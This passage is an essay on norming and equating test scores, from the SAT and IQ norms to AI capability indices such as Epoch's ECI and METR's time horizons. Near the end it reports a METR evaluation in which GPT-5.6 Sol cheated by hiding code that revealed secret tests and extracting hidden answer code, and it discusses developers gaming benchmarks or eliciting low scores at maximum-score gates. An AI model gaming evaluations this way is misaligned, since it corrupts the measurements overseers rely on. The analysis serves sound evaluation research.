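The premise that the reference group is still a fair comparison is least plausible when a test has recently begun to decide something important. Moses lists the stakes of a test, people's reasons for taking it and how they prepare among the conditions that can affect comparisons between versions, and notes that test developers don't directly control them. Some reference groups are just the people who were available when the developers built the test, and they had little reason to prepare. Later candidates do have a reason once the result matters, so using the test for important decisions makes the old reference group a worse comparison.

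For a maximum-score gate, the corresponding assumption is that the new model's abilities were elicited as thoroughly as the reference models'. If evaluators worked hard to bring out the reference models' full ability but a developer makes little effort with its own model, the new model's z-score will be misleadingly low.

### Keeping a cutoff in place when the test changes

Norming is more useful against changes in the scale. An issuer that has committed to a stored set of results can't make its scores look better by choosing a weaker comparison group each year. If the test also stays the same, a z-score of 1.0 always means the same performance.

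Few tests stay the same for long, because questions leak or become outdated. When two students take different versions of a test, the higher score may reflect an easier version rather than greater achievement (Kolen, 1988). Equating adjusts the scores for such differences in difficulty.

A common method uses anchor questions, which appear in both the old and new versions of a test. The reference group took the old version, and a new group takes the new one. Evaluators compare the groups' answers to the anchor questions to estimate how much the groups differ in ability. They attribute any remaining difference in scores to a difference in difficulty between the versions.

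Suppose the results are as follows, and the 20 anchor questions don't count towards the main score.

| | Reference group, old version | New group, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Average main score | 60 | 63 |
| Standard deviation of main scores | 10 | 10 |
| Average on the anchor questions | 12 | 13.5 |
| Standard deviation on the anchor questions | 3 | 3 |

The new group scored 1.5 questions higher on the anchor, or half a standard deviation. If it is that much more able, it should have averaged 65 on the old version. It averaged 63 on the new one, so the new version appears to be two points harder.

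Evaluators can use the anchor to convert a score of 70 on the new version to the old version's scale. In the new group, 70 is 0.7 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 15.6 on the anchor. In the reference group, 15.6 on the anchor is 1.2 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 72 on the old version. A candidate with 70 on the new version therefore gets a z-score of 1.2 against the reference group. By the same method, the cutoff of 70 on the old version becomes 68 on the new one.

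The two versions must measure the same construct under the same conditions and with equally high reliability, and ideally no candidate would have reason to prefer one to the other. Moses says real tests seldom meet these goals perfectly. He also cites a long-standing rule that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or make up at least 20 percent of the test. The anchor should resemble the rest of the test, and if it doesn't count towards the score, candidates shouldn't be able to recognise it, because they might not try as hard on it.

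Equating goes wrong if the groups' anchor results differ for reasons other than ability. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains that the method assumes the anchor accounts for all differences in ability between the groups. Suppose the new group in the example was no more able than the reference group and did better on the anchor only because those questions had leaked. Its higher average on the main test then means the new version was three points easier, so a 70 on it is worth only 67 on the old version. Evaluators relying on the anchor convert it to 72 instead. They make the same five-point error for everyone who takes the new version, including candidates who never saw the leaked questions. Anchor questions are especially likely to leak because evaluators have to reuse them.

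New questions protect a test against memorised answers, but equating can carry other inflation from one version to the next. If the new group has practised the style of question and improves equally on the anchor questions and the new ones, evaluators will treat the whole gain as ability.

### Two graders and a shared test

Norming can also correct for a lenient grader if the students of different graders take a shared test. Suppose a strict grader gives students the grades they deserve, while a lenient one adds 0.4 points to every grade. Each grader has three students, and a scholarship requires a grade of 3.0.

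| Student | Grader | Deserved grade | Grade given | Shared test score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Strict | 2.4 | 2.4 | 60 | 50 |
| Q | Strict | 2.8 | 2.8 | 50 | 60 |
| R | Strict | 3.2 | 3.2 | 70 | 70 |
| S | Lenient | 2.8 | 3.2 | 60 | 60 |
| T | Lenient | 3.2 | 3.6 | 80 | 70 |
| U | Lenient | 3.6 | 4.0 | 70 | 80 |

S qualifies on the grades given but doesn't deserve to. Comparing all six grades with one fixed set of past grades wouldn't help, because S and R, who both received a 3.2, would get the same z-score. Norming each grader's students separately would remove the leniency, but it would also remove the real difference between the two groups. Q and T would get the same score, though T deserves a higher grade.

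The shared test shows how much of the difference between the groups is real. The strict grader's students average 60 on it and the lenient grader's students average 70. The evaluator rescales each grader's grades so that their average and spread match those of the same students' test scores. In both groups, 0.4 grade points correspond to 10 test points. The last column of the table shows the rescaled scores. On the strict grader's scale, scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 correspond to grades of 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6, so every student gets the grade they deserve, and S no longer qualifies.

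Several school systems use this procedure, called statistical moderation. Without it, students would get higher marks for the same work at schools with easier tasks and generous marking, according to *Statistical moderation* by VCAA, the examination authority in Victoria, Australia. The adjustment can raise or lower a student's original school score, according to *Why is there no statistical moderation in the redesigned system?* by ACER, an Australian research organisation. The Australian Capital Territory uses a separate scaling test as the shared measure, as ACT BSSS's *What is Moderation* describes. *Statistical moderation of school-based assessment in GCSEs* compares several methods and identifies matching the average and spread as the most common. Teachers in the Australian Capital Territory also moderate without statistics, by reviewing samples of one another's marked work against common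 standards.

Moderation corrects only differences between groups. VCAA points out that it never changes the rank order within a school. If the lenient grader had added 0.8 points to S's grade and nothing to T's, S would have stayed ahead of T after the adjustment.

Students also have to get equal preparation for the shared test. If the lenient grader coached all three students and raised their test scores by 10 points each, their adjusted scores would also rise by 10 points. That equals 0.4 grade points on the strict grader's scale, the same amount the adjustment had removed.

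The correction works by comparing students who took the same test, so it needs a permanent reference group only if the adjusted grades have to mean the same thing from year to year. In that case, the evaluator also has to equate each year's shared test to the previous year's.

### The SAT's 1941 scale

The SAT, the American college admission test, kept a fixed reference for half a century, but it began with cohort norming. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) recounts the history. From 1926 to 1939, the test's makers set the average score of each group of test takers to 500 and the standard deviation to 100. This caused little trouble until 1938, when they began to hold the test twice a year. They gave both groups an average of 500 although the groups differed in ability, so a student who took the test alongside stronger candidates got a lower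 score for the same performance.

The scores of the 10,654 students who took the verbal test in April 1941 set its scale for the next 54 years. The test makers equated each new edition to that scale through questions it shared with earlier editions. In 1942, they tied the mathematics scale to the verbal scale by matching students' mathematics scores to their verbal scores. This gave the two subjects similar scales, but it wasn't strictly equating, because the tests measure different constructs.

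Errors can accumulate across a chain of equated editions. If each link is typically off by 2 points and the errors are independent, the typical error after 25 links is 2 × √25 = 10 points. If every link is off by 2 points in the same direction, the error is 50 points. Researchers therefore have to check whether the scale has drifted, meaning that the same score no longer represents the same performance. Modu and Stern (1975) checked the SAT for drift between 1963 and 1973 in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, following an earlier study of 1944 to 1963.

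More recently, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012) tested the scale directly in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*. They had students take a 2005 edition alongside one from 2010, then recalculated how the older edition's raw scores should convert to scaled scores. They found at most a moderate upward drift in reading and mathematics. This is good evidence that careful equating can keep a scale nearly stable for five years. It doesn't show whether students had begun to prepare more for the SAT in general, since that would have raised their scores on both editions.

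The 1941 scale stayed in use, but its reference group became less and less relevant. Most of its members had been applying to a small number of selective colleges in the East. By 1961 the College Board, which owns the test, had grown from 44 member colleges to 350, and many more kinds of students were taking it. A review that year led by S. S. Wilks nevertheless recommended keeping the scale and publishing up-to-date norms beside it. By 1990 the average score was 422 on the verbal test and 475 on the mathematics test. Education Week (1994) reported that many students, parents and teachers wrongly thought that a score below 500 was below average, and that 450 in one subject was as good as 450 in the other.

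The old scale had also stopped working properly at the top. On some editions, a perfect verbal paper earned only 760 to 780 after equating, but College Board policy guaranteed it an 800. Leaving out one of the 85 questions could then lower a student's score by 30 to 40 points. One way to smooth this gap was to add 10, 20 or 30 points to scores from about 690 upwards, which made high scores from different editions harder to compare. The issuer was adjusting scores to satisfy that rule even though the reference group had never changed.

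In April 1995 the College Board moved to a new reference group of about 1,052,000 students due to finish high school in 1990. It set the average in both subjects to 500 and the standard deviation to 110. A verbal performance that had earned a 420 now earned a 500. The College Board marked the new scores with an R until 2001. Critics still accused it of dumbing down the test, though it had not made the questions easier.

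This change is a large-scale example of relabelling. On the old scale, women in the 1990 group had median scores of 410 in the verbal test and 450 in mathematics, so they seemed to be better at mathematics. On the new scale, the same women had medians of 500 in the verbal test and 480 in mathematics, so they seemed to be better at verbal tasks. Within each edition of each test, students stayed in the same order, except where rounding created or broke ties. Dorans, a statistician who worked on the change, writes that neither scale is the true one and that people should choose the more useful one. He also acknowledges that recentring disrupted comparisons over time. The 1990 reference group was used for less time than the first, because the College Board built new scales for a redesigned SAT from a December 2014 study, according to its *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments* (2017).

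### Fixed norms and cohort norms

The main advantage of a fixed norm over a cohort norm is that it shows when a whole field has changed. From about 1963 to 1980, the SAT's verbal average fell from about 475 to about 425 and its mathematics average from about 500 to 470. If the College Board had still been resetting the average to 500 at every test, neither decline would have appeared in the reported averages. Cohort norms hide improvement in the same way. If all five candidates in the earlier example become 10 points more able, their average also rises by 10, so each candidate's distance from it stays the same.

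Cohort norms deal better with inflation that affects everyone equally. If the 10 points come from memorised questions and not from ability, comparing each candidate with the new average removes them, while with a fixed norm they look like progress. Neither method shows whether the gain came from memorisation or ability. The College Board's fixed scale showed that scores had fallen, but in the 1970s a special panel had to investigate why.

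When preparation is unequal, a gate based on cohort norms can also harm honest candidates. Suppose only the top two of the five pass. On true ability, the candidates with 80 and 72 would pass. On the inflated scores, the candidate with ability 60 takes second place, so the honest candidate with ability 72 fails. With the fixed cutoff of 70, the candidate with ability 60 still passes undeservedly, but the candidate with ability 72 passes as well.

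A cohort norm is also a poor basis for a safety requirement, because some systems will always be the safest of their year even if none is safe enough to release.

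## What happened to fixed norms in schools and intelligence testing

American elementary schools used fixed-reference norming on a national scale in the 1980s. Publishers such as McGraw-Hill compared pupils with a sample that had taken the same test some years earlier. Schools reported the results as percentiles, and most people took the 50th percentile to be the national average. By 1987 nearly every state was scoring above the 50th percentile.

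### Every state above average

John Jacob Cannell, a physician, became suspicious of West Virginia's test scores. The state's third-graders scored at the 65th percentile on a commercial test and its sixth-graders at the 62nd, although its college entrance scores were the third lowest in the country. He and a small citizens' group wrote to the school superintendents and testing coordinators of all 50 states, and every state eventually answered.

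Cannell (1987) reported in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* that all 32 states that tested their pupils statewide were above the norm. In the other 18, where districts ran their own tests, he telephoned the largest districts, and most of those he surveyed in each state were above the norm too. Of the 3,503 districts for which he had results, 2,857 (82 percent) were above it. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio comedy's fictional town where all the children are above average.

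The figures are rough, because Cannell took the results in whatever form the states supplied. Nevada reported that 93 percent of its third-graders were in "stanine 4 or above", but that band contains 77 percent of a norm group. Hawaii's third-graders were at the 42nd percentile in reading, but the state counted as above average because they did much better in mathematics. Cannell estimated by extrapolation that 90 percent of all districts were above the norm, and he checked this only in Michigan, where 35 of 40 districts were.

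Still, no correction of this kind would bring the country down to the 50th percentile, and a repeat of the survey gave much the same result. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Help Students Cheat on Tests, Study Charges* reports that 83 percent of 5,143 elementary districts in the later survey were above the norm. Louisiana and Arizona were the only states not above the norm, and both had recently started using new tests.

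Every state can be above the norm. Half of today's pupils must score below today's median, but all of them could score above the median of an earlier group. The question is why the states' scores rose.

### Better pupils, practised pupils or a poor comparison

The publishers answered that pupils had improved since the norms were set. In 1988 Paul L. Williams, director of research at CTB/McGraw-Hill, told Education Week that "the gains are real". His company had found that pupils in 1987 were ahead of a 1981 comparison group by about 7 percentile points in reading and 14 in mathematics. On another of its tests, scores had risen by about 10 points in both subjects between 1978 and 1985.

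A rise of 10 points would put an average pupil at the 60th percentile of the older group, roughly where many states scored. If the whole rise came from learning, the scores were not inflated. The mistake was to call a group from 1981 the national average. But a fixed norm can't show how much of a rise came from learning and how much from practice.

Cannell doubted that old norms were the whole explanation, because some states scored well above the 50th percentile on tests whose norms were only a year old. The publisher of the Metropolitan Achievement Test set new norms in the 1984–85 school year, and Arkansas and Oklahoma scored at percentiles in the 60s when they used the test a year later. He also thought the norms were wrong from the start, because the norm group had no special preparation and included more special education pupils than schools later tested. Leaving out the weakest tenth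 of a school's pupils is enough to put the median of the rest at the 55th percentile of the full group, without any extra learning or practice.

His other reason was that most districts reused the same questions every year. California and Maine used many versions of their tests, and Wisconsin tested different schools each year. None of the three reported an improvement in the latest year, while every state that reused a commercial test did. Three states are too few to be conclusive, but we would expect this pattern if teachers had become familiar with the questions.

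Scores in Washington, D.C., fell by 20 percentile points in 1986, when it replaced a 17-year-old test with a five-year-old one. The new test had both newer norms and unfamiliar questions, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed. West Virginia changed to a newer test without a significant drop. Cannell suspected that publishers had made some new editions easier, and a readability formula gave him some support, though he admitted that his group were not testing experts.

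Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990), in *Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms*, followed up his findings. If pupils have learnt more, their scores should also rise on other tests of the same subject. The obvious comparison was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, with secure questions and no consequences for their schools. According to Shepard's summary in *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, states and districts reported larger gains than NAEP results could corroborate. Some of the reported improvement could therefore have been real, but not all of it.

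Scores tend to rise the longer a test is in use, according to EBSCO's *Norm-Referenced Testing*. Ageing norms and growing familiarity with the test explain this equally well. Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*, writes that old norms, reused test forms, excluded pupils and narrow teaching can each raise scores. All four could operate at once.

Researchers also disagree about why schools could inflate their scores. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames lax test security rather than high stakes. Shepard thinks outright cheating was a small part of it. In her view, teachers gave pupils extensive practice with the same kinds of questions in the same format, which better security wouldn't prevent. Utah's results suggest that security can't explain everything. A sample of fifth-graders tested there under strict security, with no regular teachers giving the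 test, still scored at the 59th percentile in reading and the 65th in mathematics. But the norms were three years old by then, so some of Utah's advantage may have been real progress.

### A district goes back to its old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, found a way to separate the effect of familiarity with a test from the effect of the age of its norms. They studied a large, poor urban school district, which they kept anonymous. Until spring 1986, the district gave its third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C. In 1987 it switched to a similar one, Test B, with norms seven years newer. The district published the results, and schools were under pressure to do well.

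The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in years and months of schooling. An average third-grader tested in spring scores 3.7, meaning the seventh month of third grade. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools that had not used it for four years. The table shows the score of the median school.

| | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 | Test C again, on newer norms |
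|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 | 3.7 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 to 3.2 |

In mathematics, scores dropped by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered over the next three years, mostly in the first. The published results showed six months' worth of progress after the drop, but later third-graders who took the old test scored about four months behind the third-graders of 1986.

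Both sets of results on Test C come from the same questions and the same norms, so neither a harder test nor an ageing norm group can explain the difference. But schools were preparing pupils for Test C in 1986 and for Test B in 1990. If the two groups of children were equally able, preparation for Test C accounts for the four-month difference. If the later group was less able, the inflation on Test C was smaller, but then the rise on Test B is hard to explain as learning.

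The age of the norms did affect the scores. When Koretz and colleagues converted the 1990 results on Test C to norms about as recent as Test B's, the median fell by another month or two, to 3.7. That is average for the grade, but Test B put the same district six months above average, even though the two sets of norms were now nearly the same age.

Pupils might have done badly on Test C because they didn't care about a test given by visiting researchers. To check, the researchers gave other pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's testing. Scores stayed within one month of the official ones. Low effort should have lowered them, though recent practice may have hidden some of the drop.

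The result for the parallel form also suggests that pupils had not just memorised answers. They did about as well on new questions, provided the questions looked like the ones they had practised. Equating carries this kind of inflation over to new versions of a test.

A change in the district's population is an unlikely explanation, since the share of minority pupils in the sampled schools hardly changed on average. The researchers also gave pupils an alternative test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, such as open-ended questions. Because such questions may be harder, the researchers had equated the two tests in two other districts. The district's pupils still scored seven months lower on the alternative test than on Test B in mathematics and three months lower in reading.

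The gains were also very uneven. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored more than three years lower. Five others scored slightly higher on Test C. The Test B scale stretches high scores, which accounts for some of the extremes. As with the five candidates, subtracting the typical gain from every result would not have corrected for these differences.

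The reading results are harder to interpret. Scores fell by eight months when the district changed tests and never recovered, and by 1990 the median schools' results on the two tests differed little. The repeat of Test C still showed a loss of four months since 1986. Schools may have inflated their scores on the old reading test and failed to inflate them on the new one, but the researchers don't explain why schools could inflate scores on the new test only in mathematics. The study also covers only one grade in one district, and the researchers, who called the results preliminary, had expected to find inflation.

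Koretz later told Education Week that the rise after a new test was "pretty much universal", with scores starting low, climbing quickly for a couple of years, levelling off and eventually slipping. *Study Disputes 'Plateau Effect' in Test Scores* (Sawchuk, 2009) reports that a later study found the levelling-off in some states but not nationwide. The shape of the curve is weak evidence of inflation, because teachers getting better at teaching a new curriculum could produce the same rise, and distinguishing the two in the district took a second test.

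### Texas and the national assessment

In the 1990s Texas reported large gains on its own test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). The test measured pupils against a passing standard, so old norms could not have produced the gains. In the RAND paper *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the gains with the state's results on NAEP.

Some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth-graders gained significantly more in mathematics on the national assessment than fourth-graders nationwide, but they gained less than on the state's own test. The researchers also found large discrepancies between the two tests in the gap between white and minority pupils, according to Education World.

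The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, when Governor George W. Bush of Texas was campaigning on his education record. His staff called the paper unfair or inaccurate, and a New York Times opinion piece, *The Real Improvement in Texas Schools* (2000), called it flawed and misleading. Another RAND team had recently praised Texas's progress on the same national assessment, NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treats the two reports as directly conflicting, since Klein's team considered the state's overall NAEP gains small and similar to the nation's. The reports do disagree about how well Texas did compared with other states, but even the more favourable account of its NAEP results wouldn't show that the much larger gains on the state test were all real.

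The Texas comparison is weaker evidence than the district experiment because the two tests didn't cover exactly the same material. Pupils may have learnt things that the state tested and the national assessment did not. Linn warns that a divergence between such results doesn't prove that the national assessment is right and the state's test misleading. The district experiment avoids that objection because the district itself had chosen and used Test C. Still, the Texas comparison suggests that changing from norms to a fixed standard doesn't remove the problem.

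### Intelligence tests and the cutoff near 70

Few people train for intelligence tests, so IQ scores show what happens to a fixed reference when there is little gaming of the test. Test makers set the norm group's average score to 100 and its standard deviation to 15. A score of about 70, two standard deviations below the average, is a common marker for intellectual disability.

During the twentieth century, people in many countries got better at intelligence tests from one generation to the next. This is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. In the United States, scores rose by about 3 points per decade. Rates differ between tests and periods, and in some countries scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. The table shows how a steady rise of 3 points per decade affects scores on a test with old norms, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and everyone gains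 equally.

| Age of the norms | Average score today | Score of a person who would get 70 on new norms | Share of people below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 70 | 2.3% |
| 10 years | 103 | 73 | 1.4% |
| 20 years | 106 | 76 | 0.8% |

After 20 years, nearly two thirds of the people who would score below 70 on new norms score above 70 on the old ones. When a publisher releases a new edition, the number of people below the cutoff almost triples, although nobody's ability has changed.

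Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003) studied American pupils whom school psychologists had tested more than once. Pupils who scored around or somewhat below the cutoff for intellectual disability lost 5.6 points on average when the second test was a newly normed edition, and they were more likely to be diagnosed with intellectual disability than similar pupils who took the same edition twice. The comparison with the second group shows that the drop wasn't just ordinary fluctuation between tests. Whether a child qualified for special education could depend on which edition the psychologist used.

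In American criminal law, a few IQ points can decide whether a person may be executed. The Supreme Court banned the execution of intellectually disabled people in 2002. In 2014 and 2017, it held that states should consider other evidence in borderline cases because IQ tests have a margin of error (Newswav, *Supreme Court blocks state from executing inmate with borderline intellectual disability*).

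Some psychologists and defence lawyers want courts to correct for old norms as well, by subtracting about 0.3 points for each year between the norming of the test and the day the defendant took it. A score of 74 would then fall below 70 if the norms were more than 13 years old. They argue that the diagnosis depends on how a person compares with the population of the time, and an uncorrected score compares them with an earlier one. Opponents reply that the rise in scores is an average over large groups and may not apply to one person, especially at the bottom of the scale. They add that psychologists don't usually make this correction outside court. American courts have ruled both ways.

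Both objections have some merit, but the one about averages is weaker than it seems. Leaving the score alone also assumes a rate of change, and for a test with old norms, zero is probably less accurate than 0.3 points a year. Using a recently normed test avoids this dispute for current scores, but lawyers also have to show that the disability began in childhood, and childhood scores come from whatever test the school used at the time.

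The Supreme Court's latest case about IQ cutoffs concerned how courts should assess several scores near the cutoff, not how old the norms were. Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama for a murder, had five IQ scores between 72 and 78, according to SCOTUSblog. The Arc's *Hamm v. Smith Explained* reports that the Court dismissed the case by five votes to four on 21 May 2026 without answering the question. PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* notes that this leaves the lower court's ruling in Smith's favour in place. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the Court was "not equipped in this case to provide any meaningful guidance" on multiple scores, according to KPLC's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama death penalty case* (2026).

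Averaging several scores reduces random error, which pushes some results up and others down, but it doesn't correct for old norms. If five tests all have norms that are 15 years old, each score is about 4.5 points too high, and so is their average.

A defendant in such a case also has a reason to score low, as a developer does at a maximum-score gate. Justice Thomas wrote in his dissent that Smith had tried to convince courts that he was "not intelligent enough to be executed", as KPLC reports. Smith's school records, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith*, contained two earlier scores of 75 and 74. A schoolchild does not have a defendant's reason to score low, so these scores are better protected against deliberate failure than scores from tests taken after an arrest. They are also the most likely to need a correction for the age of the norms.

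### What new norms can repair

New norms correct the drift in IQ scores almost completely. They bring the average back to 100 and restore the meaning of a score of 70. But scores shift suddenly on the day the norms are published, which reclassifies some people who haven't changed.

Newer norms would have done much less for the school district. They lowered its results on the old mathematics test by a month or two, but the six-month gap between its results on the two tests remained. Even a norm group that had practised for Test B as much as the district's pupils had would have removed only the average gain. The school that did three years better on Test B than on Test C would have kept its advantage over the other schools.

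New norms don't correct for schools excluding pupils from a test either, unless the norm group excludes the same kinds of pupils. This problem is separate from outdated norms, and it isn't always gaming, since a school may have good reasons to excuse some children.

In the 1980s most test publishers renewed their norms every five to seven years, according to Education Week. Cannell wanted them to update the averages and replace the questions every year, while keeping a link to past results. Updating the averages annually would have been enough to end the reports that every state was above average, because only about half of the districts could then have scored above average.

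## Fixed references for AI scores

Nobody has given AI models a reference group like the 10,654 students whose scores set the SAT's scale in 1941. The closest equivalents fix something else, such as the position of two older models, the time people need for a task, or the answers of a group of experts. They differ in how much gaming they can correct and in how well they work once models become too capable for them.

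### Two models as anchors

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. An early model gets nothing right on a hard new mathematics test, and a recent one gets almost everything right on an old language test, so neither test can measure the gap between them. The paper combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a single capability number for each model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes updated estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

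The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21.

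A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The data alone can't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The ECI instead anchors its scale to two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, values that are arbitrary like the SAT's 500.

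Pooling many tests can change how models rank, not just relabel their scores. Suppose ten tests all have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 147 that wasn't trained on any of the tests should score about 58 percent on each. A weaker model, at 145.4, should score 50 percent, but its developer trains it on one of the tests and it scores 72 percent there. That score alone suggests a capability of about 150, which would put the weaker model ahead. A least-squares fit to all ten scores puts it at about 145.8, behind the stronger model. The inflated score also stands out because it is 22 points higher than the weaker model's other nine.

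The method can also remove inflation that all models share on one test. If every model gains equally, the fit treats the test as easier and leaves the capability estimates unchanged, much as statistical moderation removes the extra marks a lenient grader gives. But if the developer of the weaker model trains it on all ten tests and it scores 72 percent on each, its estimated capability is 150 and no score stands out. If developers generally prepare later models more thoroughly than they did the two anchors, the extra preparation looks like progress.

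An unexpectedly high score doesn't prove gaming either. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They read this as weak evidence that the companies had specialised in different skills. But a company that had trained on questions resembling the coding benchmark would produce the same pattern.

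Overlapping tests weaken the protection of pooling. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts twice in the fit, and a developer that prepares for a popular kind of test gains on all its near-copies. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by comparing written descriptions of the tests and giving less weight to those whose descriptions closely resemble many others.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* concedes that the index overestimates some models because developers can optimise for certain benchmarks. It also says that developers may report only their best results, and that Epoch reduces this bias by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. The original dataset was less strict, because Ho and colleagues used the highest score when a model had several from different settings. Settings can affect scores as much as they did for GPT-6 Astra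 on ARC-AGI-3.

When old benchmarks become too easy, Epoch adds harder ones and links the two sets through models tested on both. The links are weakest for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates how hard they are. Epoch only rates models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that got almost everything right on every available test would get no rating. Each update re-estimates everything together, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

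### How much gaming could the test detect?

Ho and colleagues used the same method to look for gaming. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. If developers train for these benchmarks, or publish only flattering results, models should look more capable on them than on others. The researchers made separate estimates of the models' capabilities from nine optimized-for benchmarks and from ten others, all from 2024 or later so that their difficulty was similar. They included the same anchor benchmark in both sets to put the estimates on one scale, and repeated the analysis with different anchors.

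Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, equal to two to three months of progress at the rates the paper estimates. The researchers then split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. It appeared in 10 to 37 percent of the splits, depending on the anchor, and in 22 percent on average. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting.

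The paper doesn't report how large a gap the test could have detected, but these percentages allow a rough estimate. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, a gap would have to reach about 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so the test could have missed inflation large enough to reorder all ten.

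The design also can't detect gains that all models share. If training for the reported benchmarks helped every model equally, the fitted difficulty of those benchmarks would be lower, and the two capability estimates would still agree. Only gains that differ between models can make the estimates diverge, and some of those could cancel out because the researchers averaged over models. The "optimized-for" benchmarks are also not cleanly separated from the rest, because a benchmark counts as a target for every company once one company has reported it, and developers can train for tests they never mention.

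The result rules out very large differences of the kind the test could detect, and the test is the most direct check anyone has made on a scale of this sort. But it found a gap in the direction that gaming would produce and was too weak to confirm it, so the result isn't evidence that the scores are free of gaming. The scores also came from public benchmarks that didn't decide deployment, so the test can't show what developers would do if the index decided it. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, funded the work and employs two of the five authors.

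### Measuring models in human hours

METR uses the time skilled people take on a task as its reference. It gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take these people anywhere from a few minutes to about a day, and records how often the model succeeds. It then fits a curve of success against human time to find the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon isn't how long the model works, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

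The calculation resembles the ECI's but uses human time instead of estimated difficulty. A new model's results can change the ECI's estimate of how hard a benchmark is, but they can't change how long a person took to repair a program. Time also has a meaning outside the test, unlike ECI points. The two scales agree quite well. Ho and colleagues used some models to fit a conversion from capability to time horizon, which explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the remaining models. That agreement supports both measures, but heavy training on coding tests could raise both.

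In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the human times did little to settle the result. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

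| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three results use the same tasks, human times and model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

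The best way to score a cheating attempt depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is a sensible safeguard at a minimum-score gate. It is less safe at a maximum-score gate, because cheating then lowers a capable model's score and makes it more likely to stay below the threshold.

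METR also believes that its harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore change a model's time horizon by rewriting the instructions, without changing the human reference.

Models can outgrow this scale too, because its longest tasks take a person about a day. A horizon of several weeks is therefore an extrapolation. METR could add longer tasks, but it would need to find out how long people take to complete them, and one attempt at a 270-hour task would occupy a skilled programmer for almost seven weeks.

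### Percentiles among experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) comes closer to a norm in the sense used in school testing. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, and xAI uses it in its model cards. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts.

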